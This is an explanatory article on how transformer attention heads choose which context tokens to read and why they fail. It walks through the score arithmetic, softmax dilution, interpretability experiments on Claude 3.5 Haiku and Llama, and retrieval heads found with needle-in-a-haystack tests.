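# How Transformers Choose Which Context Tokens to Read, and How the Choice Goes Wrong

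## How an attention head chooses which tokens to read

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. Chat assistants produce answers by repeating this step. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer's central operation is attention, which carries information from one place in the text to another.

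If a user pastes in a contract and asks for the notice period, attention brings the number from the clause to the place where the answer begins. Sometimes it brings the wrong item. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. A user names "visual" as a preferred learning style, later changes it to "reading", and asks for the latest choice. The model answers "visual". On errors like this one, a simple classifier could usually still recover the right value from the model's internal state. How the model can hold the right value and still give the wrong answer depends on what a single attention head computes.

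### From text to the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list that developers fix before training. The models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A space before a word can change how it is split. In these models, " Ralph" with a space in front was one token, while "Ralph" without the space became "R" and "alph".

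For each token, the model stores a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models use up to tens of thousands. The residual stream at each position starts as that token's vector. Each layer in turn computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream at a position is the sum of the token's vector and everything earlier layers have added there. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

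Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Any information a position's vector contains about the rest of the text therefore came through attention.

After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one number per vocabulary entry, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Take this text:

"Dana's train leaves at nine. Omar's train leaves at six. Dana's train leaves at"

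The model has to predict the next token from the vector at the last "at". This is the answer position, the last position before the answer. The stored vector for "at" contains nothing about nine o'clock, so some attention head has to bring that information to the answer position.

### One head, step by step

An attention head consists of four matrices of numbers, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which training sets and which then stay the same for every text. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ for the stream at some earlier position. (Models rescale the stream before a head reads it. The formulas below leave that out.) The head first computes three short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long:

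$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_j = W_K x_j \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what would count as a match for the current position. The key $k_j$ encodes the earlier position's features that are compared with the query, and the value $v_j$ is what the head passes on if it reads that position. Here and below, "reading" a position only means giving it weight.

Next the head compares the query with every key. The attention score is their scaled dot product:

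$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. A dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, zero when they have nothing in common, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose, for the train example, that vectors have only four entries, and that the first stands for "concerns Dana" and the second for "is a time of day". The query at the last "at" is (2, 2, 0, 0). The key at "nine" is (2, 2, 0, 1), so the dot product is 8, and dividing by √4 = 2 gives a score of 4. The key at "six" is (0, 2, 1, 0), which matches on the time of day but not on Dana, so its score is 2. The key at the first "train" is (1, −1, 0, 0), and its score is 0. The vectors in real heads don't have such neatly labelled entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

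Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps scores in a moderate range. Vaswani and colleagues reason that if the entries of the query and key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$. With 64 entries, a typical dot product would be around 8 in size, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ brings it back to about 1. They suspect that without this step, large scores would push the next operation into a region where the training signal almost vanishes.

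Before that operation, the head applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every position after the current one to minus infinity so that those positions get no weight. The mask is necessary because the model predicts every token of a text in parallel during training, and could otherwise copy each answer from the next position. The mask also prevents later text from changing the stream at earlier positions. If a later sentence moves Dana's train to ten, the stream at "nine" stays the same, and only positions after the update can carry the information that "nine" is out of date.

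The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

All weights are positive and sum to one. Because of the exponential, one extra point of score multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. If there are only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, their weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. When nothing in the text matches, a head must still distribute its full weight, and it often puts most of it on the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

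Last, the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by the output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

In the example, the head's output at the last "at" gets 87 percent of its weight from "nine" and 12 percent from "six". The softmax never gives an unmasked token a weight of exactly zero, so the output always blends information from all the unmasked tokens.

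The key at "nine" in the example contained a "concerns Dana" entry, although the stored vector for "nine" has nothing to do with Dana. An attention head in an earlier layer must have copied that information from "Dana" to "nine". Elhage and colleagues found this use of copied information to be the major difference between models with one attention layer and models with two. Heads in a one-layer model can only match token against token, but in a two-layer model the second layer's queries and keys include what the first layer moved, which makes much more elaborate matching possible.

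### Where to read, and what to pass on

The four matrices work in pairs. Putting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} (W_Q^{\top} W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ act together, as one rule for how well two positions of the stream match. The head's output is likewise

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

in which $W_O$ and $W_V$ form one rule for what a position contributes once the head reads it. The query-key part settles where to read. The value-output part settles what is passed on. Elhage and colleagues make the separation vivid with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record all attention weights. Run it again with the recorded weights held fixed. In the second run the query-key part has no work left, and what remains, in a model made only of attention layers, is a plain linear function of the tokens. Their analysis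 covers small models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, so the clean result does not carry over whole to a large model. The division of each head into two parts does, since it follows from the formulas.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, built a task that needs both the query-key and value-output parts of an attention head. A single head receives 16 items, each with two identifying features and one of ten labels. It then receives a selector that has the same two features as one of the items, encoded differently, but no label. The head has to output that item's label, so the query-key part must find the item and the value-output part must extract the label. Trained heads were 99 percent accurate in most settings, and about 85 percent accurate when the features were continuous and the keys were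 only eight numbers long.

The team then found the directions in which the keys encoded the identifying features and swapped those components between the right item and another chosen at random. All of the attention moved to the other item. Swapping random components of the same size moved far less of it. They repeated the swap in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on heads that pick out the members of a category from a list. Swapping five dimensions of the keys could move attention from a fruit to an animal, though not all of it, so those heads must also match on features that the five dimensions miss.

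This separation can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, on reading "keep", raised the probability of both "mind" and "bay", for the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The query-key part can make the head read "keep" more or less strongly from "in" or from "at", but it cannot change what "keep" contributes once read. A head that helps with both phrases therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The researchers call such cases bugs and often found them in one-layer models.

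### How distance enters the score

Apart from the mask, nothing in these formulas depends on a token's position. The original transformer encoded word order by adding a wave-shaped position signal to each token's vector. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), the most common method for standard attention is now rotary position encoding. It pairs up the entries of each query and key, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

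If a query at position 110 and a key at position 107 are rotated by θ per position, the query turns by 110θ and the key by 107θ, a difference of 3θ. The difference is also 3θ at positions 10 and 7. Position affects the dot product only through this difference, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions. Each pair of entries rotates at its own speed, from one radian per position down to tiny fractions of that. The slow pairs hardly change over short distances and mostly compare content. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mixture in which some entries let a head attend by distance, while entries without rotation match by meaning regardless of position.

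Rotation changes only queries and keys. *RoVE* (2026) points out that the value-output part does not depend on position, so a value from three tokens back arrives in the same form as one from three thousand back. The order of two statements can therefore affect the answer only through the scores or through something that earlier layers have written into the stream. The scores do not automatically favour the most recent statement, because the rotary score is a sum of waves that rises and falls with distance. Guo and colleagues prove that it cannot guarantee the nearest of several similar tokens the highest score.

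### Many heads at once

The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer and six layers on the side that produced the text. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. All heads in a layer compute at the same time from the same stream, and each adds its own output to it. Vaswani and colleagues described this step as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to adding each head's output separately.

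So a model doesn't choose just one token to read at a time. At the last "at" of the train example, one head may read "nine", another "Dana", another the word just before, and a head three layers further up may read something that depends on all of these. A plot of one head's attention weights, often printed in papers, shows only one of many contributions. Heads can also substitute for one another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to change how it completed a sentence. They guess that when one head stops reading a token, a head further up starts to read it instead. When they froze the attention weights of all the heads they weren't altering, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

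### Competition between tokens

Because the weights of a head sum to one, a token's weight depends on every other score as well as its own. Suppose the correct token has score $s$ and there are $k$ competitors, tokens that also match the query and draw attention away from the correct one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all competitors score exactly $D$ lower. The correct token's share of the attention that falls on this group is

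$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + k\,e^{s-D}} = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-D}}$$

The score $s$ cancels. Only the gap and the number of competitors remain.

| Gap D | 1 competitor | 4 competitors | 64 competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

With a gap of 1, the correct token gets almost three quarters of the attention against one competitor but 4 percent against 64, even though its score and the information stored at its position are the same in both cases. To keep at least half the attention against $k$ competitors, the correct token needs $k e^{-D} \le 1$. The gap $D$ must therefore be at least $\ln k$, which is 0 for one competitor, about 1.4 for four, and about 4.2 for 64.

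In practice, competitors' scores differ. Guo and colleagues give bounds for the case in which these scores lie within ε of a common level. The share then lies between the formula's values for gaps of D − ε and D + ε. With four competitors, an average gap of 1 and ε = 0.5, the share is between 0.29 and 0.53.

Although the correct token gets only 4 percent of the attention, the head still reads it more than any other token, because each of the 64 competitors gets only about 1.5 percent. The effect on the output depends on what values the competitors carry. If all 64 carry the same wrong value, that value outweighs the right one by more than twenty to one. If they carry 64 different values, the right one is still the largest single part of the mix, but its share is so small that a small contribution from another head can make a wrong value larger. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer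 model in which the chance of returning a value equals its attention weight. That model would return one of the 64 old values 96 times in 100. Under the same assumptions, a model that always outputs its most probable token would still be right.

The same problem affects any head that reads a long text, even without close competitors. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight of every token must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $R$, no token among $n$ can receive more than $e^R/n$ of the weight. For a difference of 5 and a text of 10,000 tokens, that limit is about 1.5 percent. The paper also shows that heads in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, spread their weight more evenly as the input grew longer in a task of finding the largest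 item. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that to keep a fixed share of the weight on the right tokens, the gap between their scores and the others' must grow with the logarithm of the text's length. It proposes replacing the softmax with a function that gives exactly zero weight to tokens that score far enough below the best.

The gap needed to prevent dilution grows only logarithmically with the number of competitors, and a trained model could produce larger gaps when there are more of them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a head that reliably marked the latest of several statements could escape the dilution in their result by widening the gap as statements accumulated. Their formula describes a head whose gap stays constant. Measurements are needed to tell whether the gaps in real models grow enough to prevent dilution.

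### Probes, patching and ablation

Researchers who want to know where a wrong answer came from have three standard tools, and each answers a different question.

A linear probe tests whether a piece of information is present in an internal state. For the train example, one would run the model on a few thousand texts with different names and times, save the residual stream at the answer position, and train a simple classifier to predict the correct departure time from the saved vector alone. If the classifier picks the right time on texts it was not trained on, the time is decodable at that position. To check that the score reflects the model and not the flexibility of the classifier, Guo and colleagues also train probes on randomly shuffled labels, which should do no better than chance. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

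Patching tests whether an internal state affects the answer by copying it from one run into another. Say the model wrongly completes the train text with "six", but answers "nine" when the second sentence reads "Omar's bus leaves at six". The researcher repeats the failing run and replaces one internal state, such as the key at "six", with the same state from the successful run. If the answer changes to "nine", the key at "six" was part of the cause. Researchers usually measure the effect by subtracting the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's. If the result is −2 in the failing run, +2 in the successful run and +1 after the replacement, the patch has recovered 75 percent of the difference between the runs.

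Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. The researcher switches off one head, for example by setting its output to zero, and runs the same texts again. If the model now fails on departure times but still does everything else, it needed that head to look them up. Removing almost any component does some damage, so the researcher also switches off randomly chosen heads in the same layers as a control. A null result is harder to interpret because, as the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests, another head may take over the missing head's work. A head that normally does the job can then look unnecessary.

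### Where an answer can be lost

According to the formulas, a model can lose an answer that its context contains at two points. The first is the choice of tokens to read. If competing tokens score higher than the right one, or if there are too many of them for the right token's lead in score to outweigh, the right value enters the residual stream at the answer position with a few percent of the weight or almost none. In the train example, the heads at the last "at" would read mostly "six".

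The other place is after reading. The head gives "nine" most of its weight and adds it to the stream as it should, but the stream is a sum, and the model's answer is the token with the highest final logit. Another head may copy "six" more strongly, or a feed-forward layer may add a preference for hours when trains usually leave. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components remove what others have written by adding its negative.

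Researchers can distinguish these cases by copying the attention weights from a successful run into the failing run and leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then answers correctly, the heads had been choosing the wrong tokens. If the heads now read "nine" and the model still answers "six", the value was lost at a later step. A probe at the answer position cannot separate the cases, because a classifier may detect even a value that received only 4 percent of the weight.

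## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a name and a multiple-choice option

An attention score is a single number, so it does not show whether a head scored "six" above "nine" because of the time of day, the shape of the sentence or something less obvious. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, arrived at its answers, but they took the attention weights as given. For a text about an Aunt Sally, their analysis showed that the model answered "Sally" because heads had read "Sally", but did not explain why the heads had read that token. In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues, from the same group, addressed this with a method that splits each score into matches between recognisable properties.

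### Splitting a score into matches

The method first rewrites the residual stream in a more readable form. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rebuilds each vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions are called features. Ideally, a feature is active only where the text has one particular property, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

Take the simplest interesting case, with two features on each side. The stream at the current position contains the directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with strengths $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The stream at the earlier position contains $g_1$ and $g_2$ with strengths $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. If $M$ stands for $W_Q^{\top} W_K / \sqrt{d}$, the score is

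$$s = \alpha_1\beta_1\, f_1^{\top} M g_1 + \alpha_1\beta_2\, f_1^{\top} M g_2 + \alpha_2\beta_1\, f_2^{\top} M g_1 + \alpha_2\beta_2\, f_2^{\top} M g_2$$

Each term pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. A term is large when both features are strongly active and the head's weights connect them. The expansion is exact because the score is bilinear, so doubling a feature's strength on either side doubles every term that includes it.

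In the train example, "nine" scored 4, with two points from the match on Dana and two from the match on the time of day. "Six" scored only the two points for the time of day. The cross terms, such as Dana with time of day, were zero because the example gave each property its own entry in the vectors. In a real head, the cross terms can take any value.

A real stream also contains a constant bias and an error, which is the part the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Both combine with the features on the other side to add more terms. Kamath and colleagues compute all the terms and list them by size.

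The researchers also need to know which heads to examine. For each head, they calculate how much of one feature's effect on a later feature passed through it. This quantity, the head loading, is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the head's value-output part turns the first feature into the second. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder at every layer, so that each step of the analysis crosses only one layer of heads.

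### Aunt Sally

Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers call this kind of copying induction. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the model predicts B. Induction takes at least two steps, in different layers.

In the first step, heads in an earlier layer attend from "Sally" to "Aunt". They do this because first-name features in the query match a feature for titles that precede names, which is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads then write "last token was Aunt" into the stream at "Sally".

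The second step happens at the second "Aunt", the answer position, where a small set of heads brings in "Sally". Their scores come mainly from matching names of any kind and names of aunts and uncles. So besides finding the token that followed the same word last time, these heads match on the kind of person the name belongs to.

To test this explanation, the team took the 3 to 10 percent of heads with the highest loadings between the two positions and reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where those heads compute their scores. The values that the heads could pass on stayed the same. Haiku then stopped copying and completed the sentence with generic names for aunts.

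The loss of copying shows that the match was necessary. The generic names show that when the lookup fails, the model still produces a fluent, plausible answer, because other parts of it can supply a typical aunt's name without reading the context. The team suspects it had to change so many heads because of the hydra effect, its name for the substitution between heads described above.

### Several matches at once

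A longer name makes it easier to see that the matches are separate. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary", Haiku adds "Sue". In the scores of the heads involved, one match pairs "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and another pairs aunt-or-uncle features on both sides. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little. A third match pairs the query's constant bias with general name features, so these heads attend more to names whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues found further matches and call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

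Because the matches add up, they can separate similar candidates. Suppose the "Mary" match and the aunt-or-uncle match are worth two points each, and the text also mentions an Uncle Ben. "Sue" has both matches and scores 4, while "Ben" has only the second and scores 2, so the softmax gives "Sue" about seven times the weight of "Ben". If the "Mary" match fails, the two names tie.

Addition also means that no single match is required. A token that meets only one condition but scores five points on it beats "Sue", which matches both conditions moderately. A program that required both conditions would correctly reject that token.

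A French example shows the same dependence on the query side. Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". When the researchers weakened the "opposite" features in the query, the model began to answer with "petit" itself or with near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

### The year World War II ended

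In the multiple-choice case, the question is "In what year did World War II end?" The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the text ends just before the answer's letter. Haiku answers "B". The letter "B" is no more related to the war than "A" or "C", so the heads must be using information from elsewhere.

They find it in a "correct answer" feature, which is active at "1945". In *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for visualising attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) identify the query feature that pairs with it, which represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query's constant bias also matches the "correct answer" feature. The heads therefore favour correct answers in any text, and favour them more when the model is about to give a multiple-choice answer. Once a head reads the right option, its value-output part passes on the letter. Kamath and colleagues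 had proposed that earlier heads copy each letter onto the text of its option, which would make the letter available there.

The team then moved the "correct answer" feature without changing the wording of the question or the options. They suppressed it in the keys from "1945" up to the start of the next year, and in other runs they also injected it into the tokens of option A or option C. The model's answer changed along with the feature.

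This experiment also shows how the mechanism can fail. The heads select whichever option earlier layers have marked as correct. If those layers mark option C (1865) instead, the heads will read it just as strongly as they now read option B. A plot of the attention weights would show the heads attending to the wrong option, even though their matching worked correctly and the error arose in the earlier layers.

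The source of the mark is only partly known. The mark depends on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but the dictionary's reconstruction error hides the rest of the inputs from other positions.

### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku uses attention to check statements as well as to choose between tokens. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", it answers "Yes", and when "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

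Two groups of heads read "banana" from the position of the colour word. In concordance heads, yellow in the query and banana in the key raise the attention score, while red and banana lower it. In discordance heads, yellow lowers the score and red raises it. When a concordance head reads "banana", it writes a feature for plausible properties into the residual stream, which leads to "Yes". A discordance head writes a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

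Both groups of heads can read the same position and start from much the same features there. The answer depends on which heads read it. In this case, later layers use the result of the match itself, so the score does more than help fetch information.

The researchers added a "red" feature to the queries of these heads and reduced a "yellow" one, without changing the word "yellow" in the text. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of just one of these heads could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No". The researchers tentatively suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

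The same heads respond to arithmetic. In "18+5=23?", a feature for numbers at intervals of five is active at "23". It matches the "5" and increases the concordance heads' attention to it. If "6" replaces the "5", the discordance heads attend to the "6" instead. Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model computed the sum before comparing it. A check like this can be right about the property it tests and still miss an error in another property.

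### What a list of matches leaves out

A list of the matches behind one score leaves out the competition between tokens. A researcher may explain all 4 points of the score for "nine" and still not know why the head reads "six", which scores 5. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including negative ones that keep a competitor's score down, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that matter, so they search by hand. The 2026 work still examined one pair of positions at a time. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow the rule "read A if it is there, otherwise B" by scoring A higher than B, and that their analysis would not detect this.

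The expansion above also omits position, since it uses one fixed matrix for every pair of tokens and so ignores rotary encoding. If a text mentions several titled people, the first step of induction has to link "Sally" to the nearest title, and the Haiku study does not show how the heads do this. When a user has updated a value, the order of the statements determines which value is correct, so an account of how the model chooses between them needs to include position.

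Explanations of single examples can also suggest a broader rule than the head follows. Luger and colleagues describe a head that links the two parts of a year, such as 1776, which Haiku's tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The matching features suggested that the head would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head read strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

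### Finding matches without a feature dictionary

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and the autoencoder leaves part of every vector in its error term. Three other approaches find the matches without one.

Lee and colleagues found the key directions that they swapped in Llama with a technique they call contrastive covariance. It begins with a property that the researchers choose, for instance being a fruit. They take queries that ask for fruit and pair each with the key of a fruit, $k_{+}$, and with the key of some other item, $k_{-}$. Multiplying every entry of the query by every entry of the key, and averaging over many examples, gives a table of which entries tend to be large together. The researchers subtract one table from the other:

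$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k_{+}^{\top}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k_{-}^{\top}]$$

The parts that the two kinds of key share cancel out. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, then splits the remainder into pairs of directions ordered by strength, with one direction in each pair for queries and the other for keys. One pair per category was enough for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries.

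The technique can also divide a score into parts. In one set of texts, nine objects lie in nine lettered boxes and the model has to name the box that holds the jam. Some heads matched partly on the object's name and partly on its place in the sequence. Lee and colleagues split the query into a part for the name, a part for the place and a remainder, and multiplied each by the keys. In one example, the name contributed more than the place, and some of the score remained unexplained. The parts also contained errors that are easy to miss in the attention weights. The place part gave some score to one wrong box, and the name part gave some to another.

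The drawback is that researchers must know which property to test. Also, in the team's artificial task, when a head had too few dimensions for both features, it stored them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered their true sizes.

Singular vectors of the head's own weights require no chosen property. The query-key matrix of any head can be written as a sum of paired directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, so that, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score becomes

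$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

This holds for every matrix, so it doesn't by itself explain why the pairs would correspond to anything meaningful. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when they do in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a small artificial model with known features. When the head had to respond to one pair of features, its strongest singular vectors came to align with that pair. All the relevant features still aligned with singular vectors when there were 20 relevant pairs among 100 features. Franco and colleagues also prove that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they deviate from this only moderately.

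Nobody knows the true features in a real language model, so the team tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of a head's preference for a token, as they should if singular vectors match features. They used texts of the form "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Anna". From the score of the token that a head read, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four pairs of singular vectors were usually enough to account for this difference. The sparse pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random, so the strengths $\sigma_k$ alone do not explain it. The counting method somewhat favors small numbers, because it stops as soon as the sum reaches the difference, and the terms left out may include positive and negative ones that cancel.

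The same group later addressed both gaps in the Haiku method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026). They split everything that earlier components wrote into the stream along a head's singular vectors. They then remove the pieces one by one, most influential first, until the head's attention weight on the token falls below a threshold. Because they recompute the softmax after each removal, a piece counts only if it raises the token's score relative to other tokens' scores. They handle rotary encoding by rotating the streams before comparing them, so each head needs only one matrix for all distances.

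They are more complete but somewhat harder to interpret. A language model wrote a short description of each piece, and a test checked whether the description fitted texts where the piece was strong better than it fitted random texts. The share of pieces that passed was 63 percent in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M, and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The pieces also varied with the prompt. In GPT-2, heads used different matches depending on which name came first, even though the task was the same.

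Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves. They train simple matrices that add up to the model's weights, under the condition that only a few matter for any given text and that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. An attention score is then a sum over pairs, each made of one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, and each pair's contribution depends on the distance between the tokens. This method therefore includes position, but it needs its own training run, and the team has applied it only to a small four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

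Most of the pieces they found extend over several heads. One pair, active on nearly all tokens, makes heads attend to the immediately preceding text. When the researchers removed its query piece, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had shown it. This suggests a second possible reason why the Haiku team had to change so many heads. If one match is spread across several heads, changing a single head removes only a fraction of it. Nobody has checked this in a model of Haiku's size.

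### Useful matches that let in the wrong token

In the same four-layer model, a query piece active on verbs such as "is" and "seems" matches a key piece active on "it". The match helps the model recognise phrases such as "it seems". Bushnaq and colleagues call the detector overzealous because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. They suspect that a better model could build a more precise detector, but they don't know whether this one is imprecise because the model is small or because the layer is early.

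Luger and colleagues found that the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku often contain heads for literal copying, while heads in the middle layers perform a looser form of induction. Some match a word with its translation or its antonym. Others match the first item of one list with the first item of another, or match kinship terms, such as "aunt" with "uncle".

A poem shows how such a head works. The word "gleam" appears for the first time, so literal induction has nothing to copy, but the head still reads the line break after an earlier "dream". The query contains a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promotes another line break, as any copying head would, so it differs from literal induction only in its looser query-key matching.

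That division matters for errors. Consider this text:

"Aunt Sally lives in Leeds. Uncle Ben lives in York. Aunt"

A head that matches only the literal word favours "Sally". A head that also matches "aunt" with "uncle" gives some of its weight to "Ben", and to that extent it copies "Ben" just as it would copy the right name. Later layers need information from elsewhere to reject it. Whether the model would answer "Ben" depends on how strongly the heads that match only the literal word favour "Sally". Luger and colleagues did not measure how often loose matches lead to wrong answers.

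The researchers looked more closely at one of the multiple-choice heads and found that none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with classifying the sentiment of a text and with dialogues between two speakers. In each case, the key marked some content as relevant, and the query signalled that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The features for these marks point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them to nearly the same direction. This lets one head serve many tasks, but it may also leave the head little basis for distinguishing two kinds of marked content in the same text. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single general function, though they are not fully convinced.

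Another head, which reads mostly between places, links countries to foreign cities more strongly than to their own, although its tokens suggest the opposite. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country drew more attention to the foreign city than to any of its own.

In one ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, at the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", this head gave the word "a" an attention weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambian features from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". A reader could not have guessed from the words alone that "a" would compete for this head's attention. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08.

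## Copying a fact from a long document

In a short text, a head that looks for an aunt's name has few other tokens to choose from. In a document of 50,000 tokens, the sentence that contains the answer may make up less than a thousandth of the text. The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, measures whether a model can find such a sentence. The tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. In a well-known version, the needle is a tip for visitors to San Francisco, who should have a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. By moving the needle and lengthening the text, the tester can see at which positions and text lengths the model fails to find it.

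### The heads that copy the needle

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to find out which attention heads do the copying, and named them retrieval heads. (The numbers below are from the version that Wu and colleagues published at a conference in 2025.) Each time the model generated a token of its answer, they looked up where each head put its largest attention weight. A head copies a token if that weight falls on a token in the needle and the model outputs the same token. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that a head copies:

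$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ stands for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for those that head $h$ copies.

Suppose the needle is "Dana hid her spare key behind the piano", which is eight tokens long, and the model answers a question about the key by repeating the whole sentence. When the model outputs "spare", a head gives its largest weight to "spare" in the needle, so this token counts as copied. The same happens with "her", "key", "behind", "the" and "piano". For "Dana" and "hid", the head gives its largest weight to the first token of the document, so these two don't count. The head has copied six of the eight tokens, so its score in this test is 0.75.

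Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model. They used three needles, texts of 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in each text. They also checked by hand that the models could not answer from their own knowledge. A head with an average above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

Every model tested had some of these heads. The tests covered models with 6 to 34 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, as well as Mixtral, which combines several expert networks. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and fewer than 1 percent scored above 0.5. Between 45 and 73 percent never copied anything. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so 3 to 6 percent would be about 30 to 60 of them.

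To test whether the model needs these heads, the team switched them off, starting with the highest-scoring. A version of Llama 2 7B trained for texts of up to 80,000 tokens scored 63.6 on the needle test with the top 20 off, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were off. With more than 50 retrieval heads off, about 5 percent of all its heads, its score fell below 50.

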